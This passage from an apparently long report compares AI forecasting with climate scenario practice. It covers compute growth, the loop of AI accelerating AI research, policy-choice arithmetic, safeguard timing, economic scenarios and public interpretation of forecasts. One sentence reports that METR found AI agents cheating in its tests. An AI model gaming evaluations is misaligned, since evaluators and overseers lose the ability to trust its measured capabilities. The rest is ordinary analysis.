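The evidence for such a limit is not strong. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated their results across five orders of magnitude of compute. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept making the runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds of improvement.

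### Why a known value would not settle capability

Even if everyone agreed that effective compute would grow 50,000-fold by 2030, forecasters would still not know which jobs AI could do. The best-established scaling laws relate compute and data to training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower loss usually goes with greater ability, but forecasters can't determine from the loss whether a model can run a month-long project or notice its own mistakes.

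Companies also teach many of the most useful skills after the first stage of training, through reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues note that the scaling laws for this stage remain largely unpublished. Two systems with the same effective compute could therefore differ a lot if one company had used more of it on, say, coding tasks. Ho and colleagues found signs of this even in benchmark scores, where Claude models did better on a coding test than their general capability predicted and worse on a test that involved images.

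Computation also matters after training. A model that works on a problem for longer often gives a better answer, and a company with more chips can run more copies at once. The tables of Ho and colleagues list how much thinking several models were allowed, because the same model can score differently with different amounts. To forecast what AI can do in 2030, one would need a second quantity for computation at run time and some idea of how far it can substitute for training.

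Climate researchers use physical models to work out how much rain will fall on a particular city under a forcing of 4.5 W/m², and those models start from the same physical laws as the forcing calculation. Nobody has an equivalent model to work out from effective compute which tasks an AI system could do.

### AI systems that do AI research

The hardest problem for any AI counterpart to forcing is that AI systems help to develop better AI systems. Suppose a forecaster prescribes threefold algorithmic gains each year until 2030, then works out that the resulting systems could double the pace of research in 2028. The prescribed gains are then too low for 2029, and raising them makes the systems more capable, which increases the gains again. Forecasters therefore need to calculate the driver and the outcome together, as the AI Futures Model does.

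Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop is. They ask whether it could keep accelerating progress even if companies added no more staff or chips. Its strength is the product of three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. They take the last number to be about 6.5, where a unit of progress means multiplying efficiency by 2.7. The middle number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means that a model scoring one point higher on Epoch's index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

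Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with experience at Anthropic. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that a model made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the effect of each additional point is increasing. The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, though this is weaker evidence about the next one.

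*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gets a less reassuring result by splitting the loop into two requirements. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and each chip has to produce more research on the tasks AI can already do. If only the share grows, companies have to spread the same chips over more tasks. If only the output per chip grows, the tasks that still need people delay the rest of the research.

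The return on each part must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for output per chip. In a simulation that drew the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli explains that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the input ranges span only the published evidence. The model also leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments and training, which could slow the loop.

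The largest source of uncertainty was the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. A self-sustaining loop appeared in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli mainly means efficiency in running models, not in training them, but estimates of the two have similar problems. Forecasters are therefore least certain about the number that most affects both the size of the driver and whether they can prescribe it at all.

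Anthropic published some direct evidence in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic sorted its research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic used its own models to rate the categories and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

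The share of work that AI takes over also differs from the gain in speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work and staff spent the freed time on the rest, they could do about 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Even so, the gap between 1.35 and the fourfold gain that staff reported is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

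Evidence from outside the companies' own surveys is more limited. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports on contributions to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool. On about 2% of working days in spring 2025, contributors added code that would normally take very high effort. A year later, the share had risen to about 8%. This suggests that AI is speeding up programming, but programming is only one part of research.

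Any effect also takes time to appear. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop with three quantities: how much improvements in AI help research, how much harder further improvements become, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. If that delay is long, a strong loop could look weak for a while.

Training compute is part of a slower loop, in which more capable systems bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their estimate, mainly for simplicity and because it takes longer to have an effect. Because of the loop, even training compute, the most physical of the four candidates, isn't fully independent of the outcome.

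### Climate has feedbacks too

A defender of the comparison could reply that the climate also has many feedbacks, yet researchers still prescribe forcing. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Scaling laws are also very regular, so capability might follow effective compute about as reliably as temperature follows forcing.

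The first part of this reply is correct as far as it goes. A feedback of strength f multiplies the original effect by

1 / (1 − f)

provided that f is below 1. Without feedbacks, doubling CO₂ would warm the planet by roughly 1.2°C. The central estimate with feedbacks is 3°C, or 2.5 times as much, which corresponds to an f of 0.6. The same formula applies to the long-run growth rate of algorithmic progress in models like the one Cunningham and colleagues use. Their estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15% also gives an f of about 0.6. A feedback of this size therefore doesn't rule out a useful forecast.

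For AI, f might change more than it does for the climate. The climate range of 2.0 to 5.1°C corresponds to an f between 0.4 and about 0.76. Cunningham and colleagues expect the AI loop to get stronger, and in about half of Tadepalli's draws it can sustain itself. Small errors in f matter much more near 1. At 0.9 the multiplier would be 10, and at 1 there is no steady growth rate to calculate.

Feedbacks in climate and AI also affect different quantities. Water vapour and ice change how much the planet warms for a given amount of CO₂, so researchers can prescribe the CO₂ and use a climate model to calculate these feedbacks. AI research changes the algorithms, which are part of effective compute, the input that corresponds to CO₂.

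The closest climate parallel is the carbon cycle, since warming changes how much CO₂ the oceans and plants absorb. Most climate models now start from emissions. AI forecasters could similarly prescribe chips, electricity or training compute, and calculate algorithmic progress inside the model. They would then have several forecasts for each level of compute, but the spread would include the uncertainty about the feedback loop.

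Scaling laws are regular enough for short forecasts with familiar methods, but they can't provide a fixed link between compute and capability for a pathway that runs for years. A new training method can change that relationship, whereas no invention changes how much heat CO₂ traps. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They also found that the best models' scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. Their test for such changes is not very reliable, since it gave a false alarm in 38% of simulated cases with no acceleration. The April change came several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Ho and colleagues think those models probably explain why progress after September 2024 was faster than the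 earlier trend predicted.

### What carries over

Much of climate practice doesn't depend on forcing, and AI forecasters could adopt it now. The simplest part is to start every scenario from the same measured values, as the new climate scenarios do. The Centre for Future Generations did something similar for AI, giving its scenarios the same 2024 value for the largest training run and the same score on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills. Where several scenarios begin the same way, it also used the same text until an event separated them. When scenarios share a starting point, readers can attribute any later difference to the assumptions, which they couldn't do if one scenario started from two-hour tasks and another from 12-hour tasks.

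Organisations could also agree on a shared baseline against which each measures its own scenarios. For AI, this could be a future in which existing laws stay in force, training compute grows 5 times a year and Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year. The OECD and GO-Science currently mean different things by "slow", but with a shared baseline both could state how far below it their slowest scenarios are. The publishers would have to repeat that the baseline is not a prediction, because "business as usual" in climate research was often mistaken for one.

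Climate teams put a storyline into a model and calculate its emissions, which can show that the story is inconsistent. The Centre for Future Generations wrote the stories for its AI scenarios first and then chose growth rates and test scores to match them, so its numbers can't yet be used to find mistakes in the stories. The Centre describes the comparison between scenarios as more informative than any single value, which is sensible.

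AI forecasters can also keep new policy out of their storylines, as GO-Science already does for action by the UK government. The Centre for Future Generations instead builds policy into its scenarios. An international safety agreement is one of its nine core factors, and laws appear throughout the plots. In one ending of "The Plateau", a scenario in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the United States, the European Union and China respond to large-scale hacking by banning open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The story has no version without the ban, so a minister can't use it to estimate what the ban achieved.

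Separating storylines from policy is harder for AI because a few companies make decisions that regulators might make in other industries, such as whether to delay a release. But a team could still write each storyline without new laws and then add one law at a time. It could also build a matrix like the climate researchers' by crossing storylines with limits on training compute. Unlike climate researchers, it could not reuse one storyline's results for another, because the same compute would produce different capabilities depending on whether companies share their algorithms.

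AI forecasters also need a way to retire scenarios. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario "The Plateau", progress has levelled off by late 2026, and a shortage of data and investment prevents companies from training larger models. But the top score on Epoch's index rose by more than 23 points between August 2025 and November 2026. The scenario was more accurate about cheating by AI agents, which METR has since found in its own tests. The publishers could therefore withdraw the dates and keep the explanation of how a plateau might happen.

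Climate researchers replaced their highest pathway only after years of argument about whether it was still plausible. AI scenarios can go out of date in months, so their publishers should decide in advance what evidence would count against each one. For example, each scenario could include a range for Epoch's index at the end of every year. If the measured value fell outside the range two years in a row, the publisher would have to revise or withdraw the scenario. Two years may be too long for a scenario that ends in 2030.

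## Which decisions does each form serve?

Some decisions require only a list of futures in which a plan should still work. Others require probabilities, dates or an estimate of AI's effect on the economy, so a forecast that suits one decision may be useless for another.

### Two ways to choose a policy

Suppose a labour ministry has to choose between a national retraining programme and a small pilot. The table gives invented net benefits, in billions of pounds, for three scenarios. The ministry assumes that exactly one of them will come true.

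| | Slow | Steady | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| National programme | −3 | 2 | 10 |
| Pilot | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If AI progress is slow, the national programme trains many people who never needed a new job. If progress is fast, the pilot is far too small.

A policy's regret in a scenario is the benefit of the best available policy minus the policy's own benefit. In the Fast scenario, for example, the pilot's regret is 10 − 2 = 8.

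| Regret | Slow | Steady | Fast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National programme | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Pilot | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Here that is the national programme, and the ministry can work this out without probabilities.

To calculate an expected value, the ministry multiplies each benefit by the probability of its scenario and adds up the results. With 40% for Slow, 45% for Steady and 15% for Fast, the expected values are

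National programme: 0.40 × (−3) + 0.45 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 = 1.2

Pilot: 0.40 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.15 × 2 = 2.05

The ministry should now choose the pilot. The regret rule gives the Fast scenario the same influence whether its chance is 15% or 1%, while the expected value depends on how likely the scenario is.

A rough probability is often enough. If Slow stays at 40%, the national programme has the higher expected value once Fast is above about 24%, so the ministry only has to judge whether Fast is more or less likely than that. But some choices are too close for the available forecasts to settle. The average answers in the LEAP survey (28% slow, 49% moderate, 23% rapid) would narrowly favour the national programme, with expected values of 2.44 to 2.21. Moving three percentage points from rapid to moderate would reverse the result, and an expert's answer to LEAP's question could differ from her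 own probability by much more than that.

The regret rule has a different weakness, because its result depends on which scenarios and policies are in the table. If the scenario builders had left out Fast, the rule would select the pilot. Adding a policy can also change the result. Suppose the ministry considers a subsidy for firms that adopt AI, with a benefit of 7 in Slow and −5 in the other two scenarios. The worst-case regrets are then 10 for the national programme, 8 for the pilot and 15 for the subsidy. The rule doesn't select the subsidy, but adding it changes the selection from the national programme to the pilot, even though the expected values of those two policies stay the same.

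### Stress-testing without numbers

GO-Science tells departments to test their policies against its five scenarios. Officials take a policy through each one and ask what would help or hinder it, who would benefit or lose, and what they would need to start, stop or change today to keep it working. They then look for actions that recur across scenarios, and separate those they can take themselves from those that depend on others. GO-Science doesn't ask them to put numbers in a table.

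GO-Science also recommends backcasting, in which officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. In a third exercise, they imagine a shock, such as a big technology company falling permanently behind the frontier, and ask which scenarios it would make more likely. This exercise partly makes up for the assumptions that all five scenarios share.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to study how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, which it thought was the strategic question. It therefore assumed high AI capability, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It examined each scenario's effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to find out whether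 the scenarios were credible, and revised them.

Using the same headings for every scenario makes the scenarios easy to compare, but dropping the two slow ones makes them a weaker test of a plan. For example, a plan to train fewer radiologists could look sound in all three remaining scenarios but leave hospitals short of staff in Slow Burn, one of the two dropped.

In its earlier report, the Government Office for Science called some actions "low regret" because they would help in every scenario, including teaching people to use AI safely and building international cooperation. Such actions can still have high regret in the technical sense. The pilot in the ministry's table is beneficial in all three scenarios, but its worst-case regret is twice that of the national programme. Departments therefore also need to consider what else they could do with the same money.

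### When a safeguard must be ready

A description of AI in 2030 is enough for some plans. A university designing a degree for students who will graduate that year mainly needs to know what AI will be able to do by then. A regulator who needs a safeguard in place before AI systems can do month-long tasks also has to know when they will be able to do them.

Suppose the safeguard takes 18 months to build. The three paths discussed with the OECD's curves all start from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and reach 620 hours in mid-2030, but pass one working month (167 hours) at very different times.

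| Path | Reaches 167 hours | Latest start for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, then flat | May 2027 | November 2025 |
| Steady | End of 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| Slow, then fast | November 2029 | May 2028 |

On the first path, a regulator who waited for the February 2026 measurement was already too late. The regulator can't work out when to start from the endpoint that the paths share.

A single curve gives one date, but the regulator also needs to know how uncertain that date is. Finishing a month early has a cost, c₁, such as slower use of harmless systems. Finishing a month late has a cost c₂. Postponing the completion date by a month saves c₁ if AI has not yet reached the threshold, and costs c₂ if it has. The two balance when

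probability that AI has already reached the threshold = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If having a safeguard a month late is nine times as bad as having it a month early, it should be ready when the probability that AI can do month-long tasks reaches 10%. For example, a forecaster might have a median doubling time of nine months and see a 10% chance that it is four months or less. The median date for month-long tasks is then December 2028, but the safeguard should be ready by May 2027. If doublings did take four months, a safeguard planned around the median would be 19 months late.

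### From AI capability to the economy

A finance ministry needs to know how AI will affect tax revenue and unemployment, and it can't learn this from a time horizon or a benchmark score. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) address such questions for the United States in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute that combines named scenarios with dated curves. They feed paths for AI into an economic model and report three cases, without assigning them probabilities.

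Five inputs describe AI in each case. Reach (m) is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, and use (d) is how often people use AI for those tasks. The gain (a) is the logarithm of the increase in productivity when they use it. The last two are the share of AI use that replaces a worker rather than assisting one (ψ) and the number of new tasks for people per automated task (ρ).

| Input, start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
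|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, m | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use, d | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain, a | 0.30 (35% more productive) | 0.45 (57%) | 0.80 (123%) |
| Automated share, ψ | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks, ρ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three cases start in mid-2026 with reach at 14% and use at 10%. Both measures then follow S-shaped curves to their 2030 values, so each case has values for every date in between.

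The model first calculates how much more productive the economy becomes. Workers receive about 60% of income, so the approximate rise is

0.6 × m × d × a

which for the substantial case is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than that, because automation makes it worthwhile to install more computers and other capital. By 2030 the capital stock in this case is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI.

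When AI automates a task, the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital. The main term in the model's formula for the labour share, the part of income that workers receive, gives a fall of

60 × (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d percentage points

or 0.6, 4.1 and 16.2 points in the three cases. The full model, which includes some smaller effects, gives 0.6, 3.9 and 14.8.

Finally, the model tracks workers who lose jobs in "cognitive" occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work. Many have to look for work in other occupations, where they are much less likely to find a job than job seekers from those occupations. In the more disruptive cases, switching is harder, so unemployment lasts longer.

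| Result, start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The extreme case gives a finance ministry information that a capability forecast wouldn't. GDP is almost a third higher, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher, so a government that mainly taxes wages would collect hardly any of the gain. Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring the income of cognitive workers would take transfers of about 9% of GDP.

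These results depend heavily on how fast wages adjust. Economists disagree about that speed, but all three cases use the same middle value. In the extreme case, unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6% if their wages can fall freely, though those wages end up 42% below the level without AI. If wages adjust very slowly, unemployment is 24%. The cases also change the pace of AI and its disruptiveness together, so comparing them doesn't show which of the two causes the harm. Readers can vary the inputs separately in an online version of the model.

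The weakest link is between AI capability and the model's inputs. Reach in 2030 is an assumption, and no formula connects it to time horizons or to Epoch's index. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that accompanies the paper, explains that the extreme case would probably require AI that improves itself. But the model takes the path of AI as given and leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Its results therefore describe how such a future might affect wages, but not whether that future is likely. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

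### What the American public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job.

Among respondents, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. By then, 39% expected it to have made a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, while 40% thought it never would. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do.

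The researchers ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher than without AI (Anthropic's web page gives 10%), unemployment was 4.6% and the labour share was 57.2%. These figures are close to the substantial case. For the middle half of respondents, the gain in GDP ranged from 3% to 19%. According to Anthropic, about 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme case.

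That 10% measures disagreement between people, not how uncertain each person is, so it isn't a probability of the extreme case. The GDP figure is a model calculation, not a public prediction. The model used the substantial case's values for everything the survey didn't ask about, which makes a result near that case more likely.

The wording of the question also changed the results a lot. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks implied that AI would be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When they were asked about their own working hours, their median answer was 27%. Cognitive work makes up about 62% of the economy's tasks, so the second answer gives a reach of 0.27 × 0.62 = 17%, which is below even the modest case.

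### Signposts

A signpost is a measurement, with a date and value set in advance, that shows which scenario is coming closer. GO-Science asks departments what they would need to monitor to tell this, but its scenarios contain few values for the years before 2030. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also recommends watching which assumptions hold in the real economy, because leading economists' estimates differ so widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Korinek's earlier scenarios include growth as high as 18% a year.

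The curves in the new economic model can be turned into signposts. Multiplying reach by use gives the share of all work in the economy that people do with AI or hand over to it, which was 14% × 10% = 1.4% in mid-2026. On the model's S-shaped curves, the ratio of the part already covered to the part remaining grows by a fixed factor each year. In the substantial case, the ratio for use starts at 10/90 = 0.111 and grows by a factor of 1.67 to 0.185 in mid-2027, which means a use of 15.6%. The same method gives a reach of 17.9%, so the share of all work would be 2.8%.

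| Share of work done with AI | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 30% |

A ministry could put its dividing lines halfway between the cases, in proportional terms. The lines would be 2.3% and 3.6% for mid-2027, and 3.7% and 7.9% for mid-2028. A measured value of 5% in mid-2028 would then count as a sign of the substantial case.

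If the measurement could be wrong by a quarter in either direction, the first year's result might not distinguish modest growth from substantial growth. A true value of 2.8% could be measured as 2.1%, which is on the modest side of the line. By mid-2028, a true value of 5.3% would be measured as between 4.0% and 6.6%, safely within the substantial range. The starting value of 1.4% is also a rough estimate, based partly on how people use Anthropic's Claude and on surveys of firms. Repeating the same measurement each year and tracking its growth would therefore be safer. In the first year, the share should grow by a factor of about 1.4, 2 or 3.2, depending on the case.

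GDP would be a much worse signpost. The approximate formula puts productivity in mid-2027 at 0.3%, 0.6% or 1.5% above its level without AI, and an ordinary recession or oil shock could easily hide such differences. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Korinek as expecting the next year or two to show how fast capabilities and adoption are growing, but warns that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. Measures of AI use diverge sooner because AI has to be used before it can raise productivity. They can't show how many workers AI will displace, though, so the ministry would need a second signpost for the share of AI use that replaces people.

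Signposts help only if there is still time to act. Suppose the figures for mid-2027 come out at the end of that year and point to the extreme case. If the ministry then needs 18 months to expand its pilot into a national programme, the programme would open in mid-2029, when AI would already be doing 23% of all work in the extreme case. The ministry could save time by preparing the expansion before the figures arrive.

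### How readers understand forecasts

A well-chosen form is of little use if readers misunderstand it. The Government Office for Science commissioned the research company Thinks to find out how members of the public saw its first set of scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, and each took part in two workshops. In the first, which was in person, they discussed the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on AI, then the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each scenario. In the second, which was online, they went through the researchers' analysis and discussed who should do what.

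The participants agreed that safety mattered most, and held government and regulators responsible for it. They found risks easier to imagine than benefits. They preferred "AI Disappoints", a scenario of slow progress, because it avoided the main risks of the others. Facilitators had told them that the scenarios focused on what could go wrong without new regulation, so this preference doesn't show how they would have compared a disappointing future with a good one.

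The participants found "Unpredictable Advanced AI" largely plausible and disagreed about "AI Disappoints", which reminded some of them of earlier technologies that fell short of the hype. They regarded "AI Disrupts the Workforce" as inevitable, although the Government Office for Science had presented it as only one of five possibilities. With 32 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the scenario persuaded them or they already expected job losses.

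The controlled experiments described here tested how people read forecasts in fields other than AI. The clearest evidence is on probabilities. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from the panel's reports. The panel uses "very likely" for a chance above 90%, but readers typically took it to mean a much lower chance, even when they had the official definitions. Putting the numbers next to the words in each sentence helped. Numbers can also improve decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had people decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast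 temperature, and trusted the forecast more.

Uncertainty bands are harder to read. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that some people think every value in a numerical range is equally likely, while others think the middle is more likely. Adding a best estimate moved more people towards the second view. In *Non-Expert Interpretations of Hurricane Forecast Uncertainty Visualizations* (2016), Ian Ruginski and colleagues found that when a forecast map showed a cone that widened over time, people tended to think the storm itself was growing. Drawing many possible tracks reduced this mistake, but in a later study by the same group, people expected more damage at a place if one of the tracks happened to cross it. A forecaster who draws individual AI trajectories over a band should therefore expect some readers to give particular lines too much weight.

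Scenarios can make people less overconfident. Paul Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that business students generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. But scenarios don't always improve forecasts. Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2019), in *When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental*, reported that such scenarios can do harm when people are forecasting demand for a product.

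None of these experiments directly tested whether readers take the middle of three scenarios as the forecast. The organisers of the 2009 climate pathways chose an even number of pathways because they worried that readers would. The nearest experimental evidence is a study of shopping choices, *Choice in Context* (1992), in which Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people two cameras, and about half chose each. When they added a third, more expensive camera, 57% chose the one now in the middle. This supports the worry only weakly, because choosing a camera is different from judging what will happen. Still, Korinek and colleagues present three cases and report that the public's answers come close to the middle one, which could easily lead readers to treat it as a forecast.
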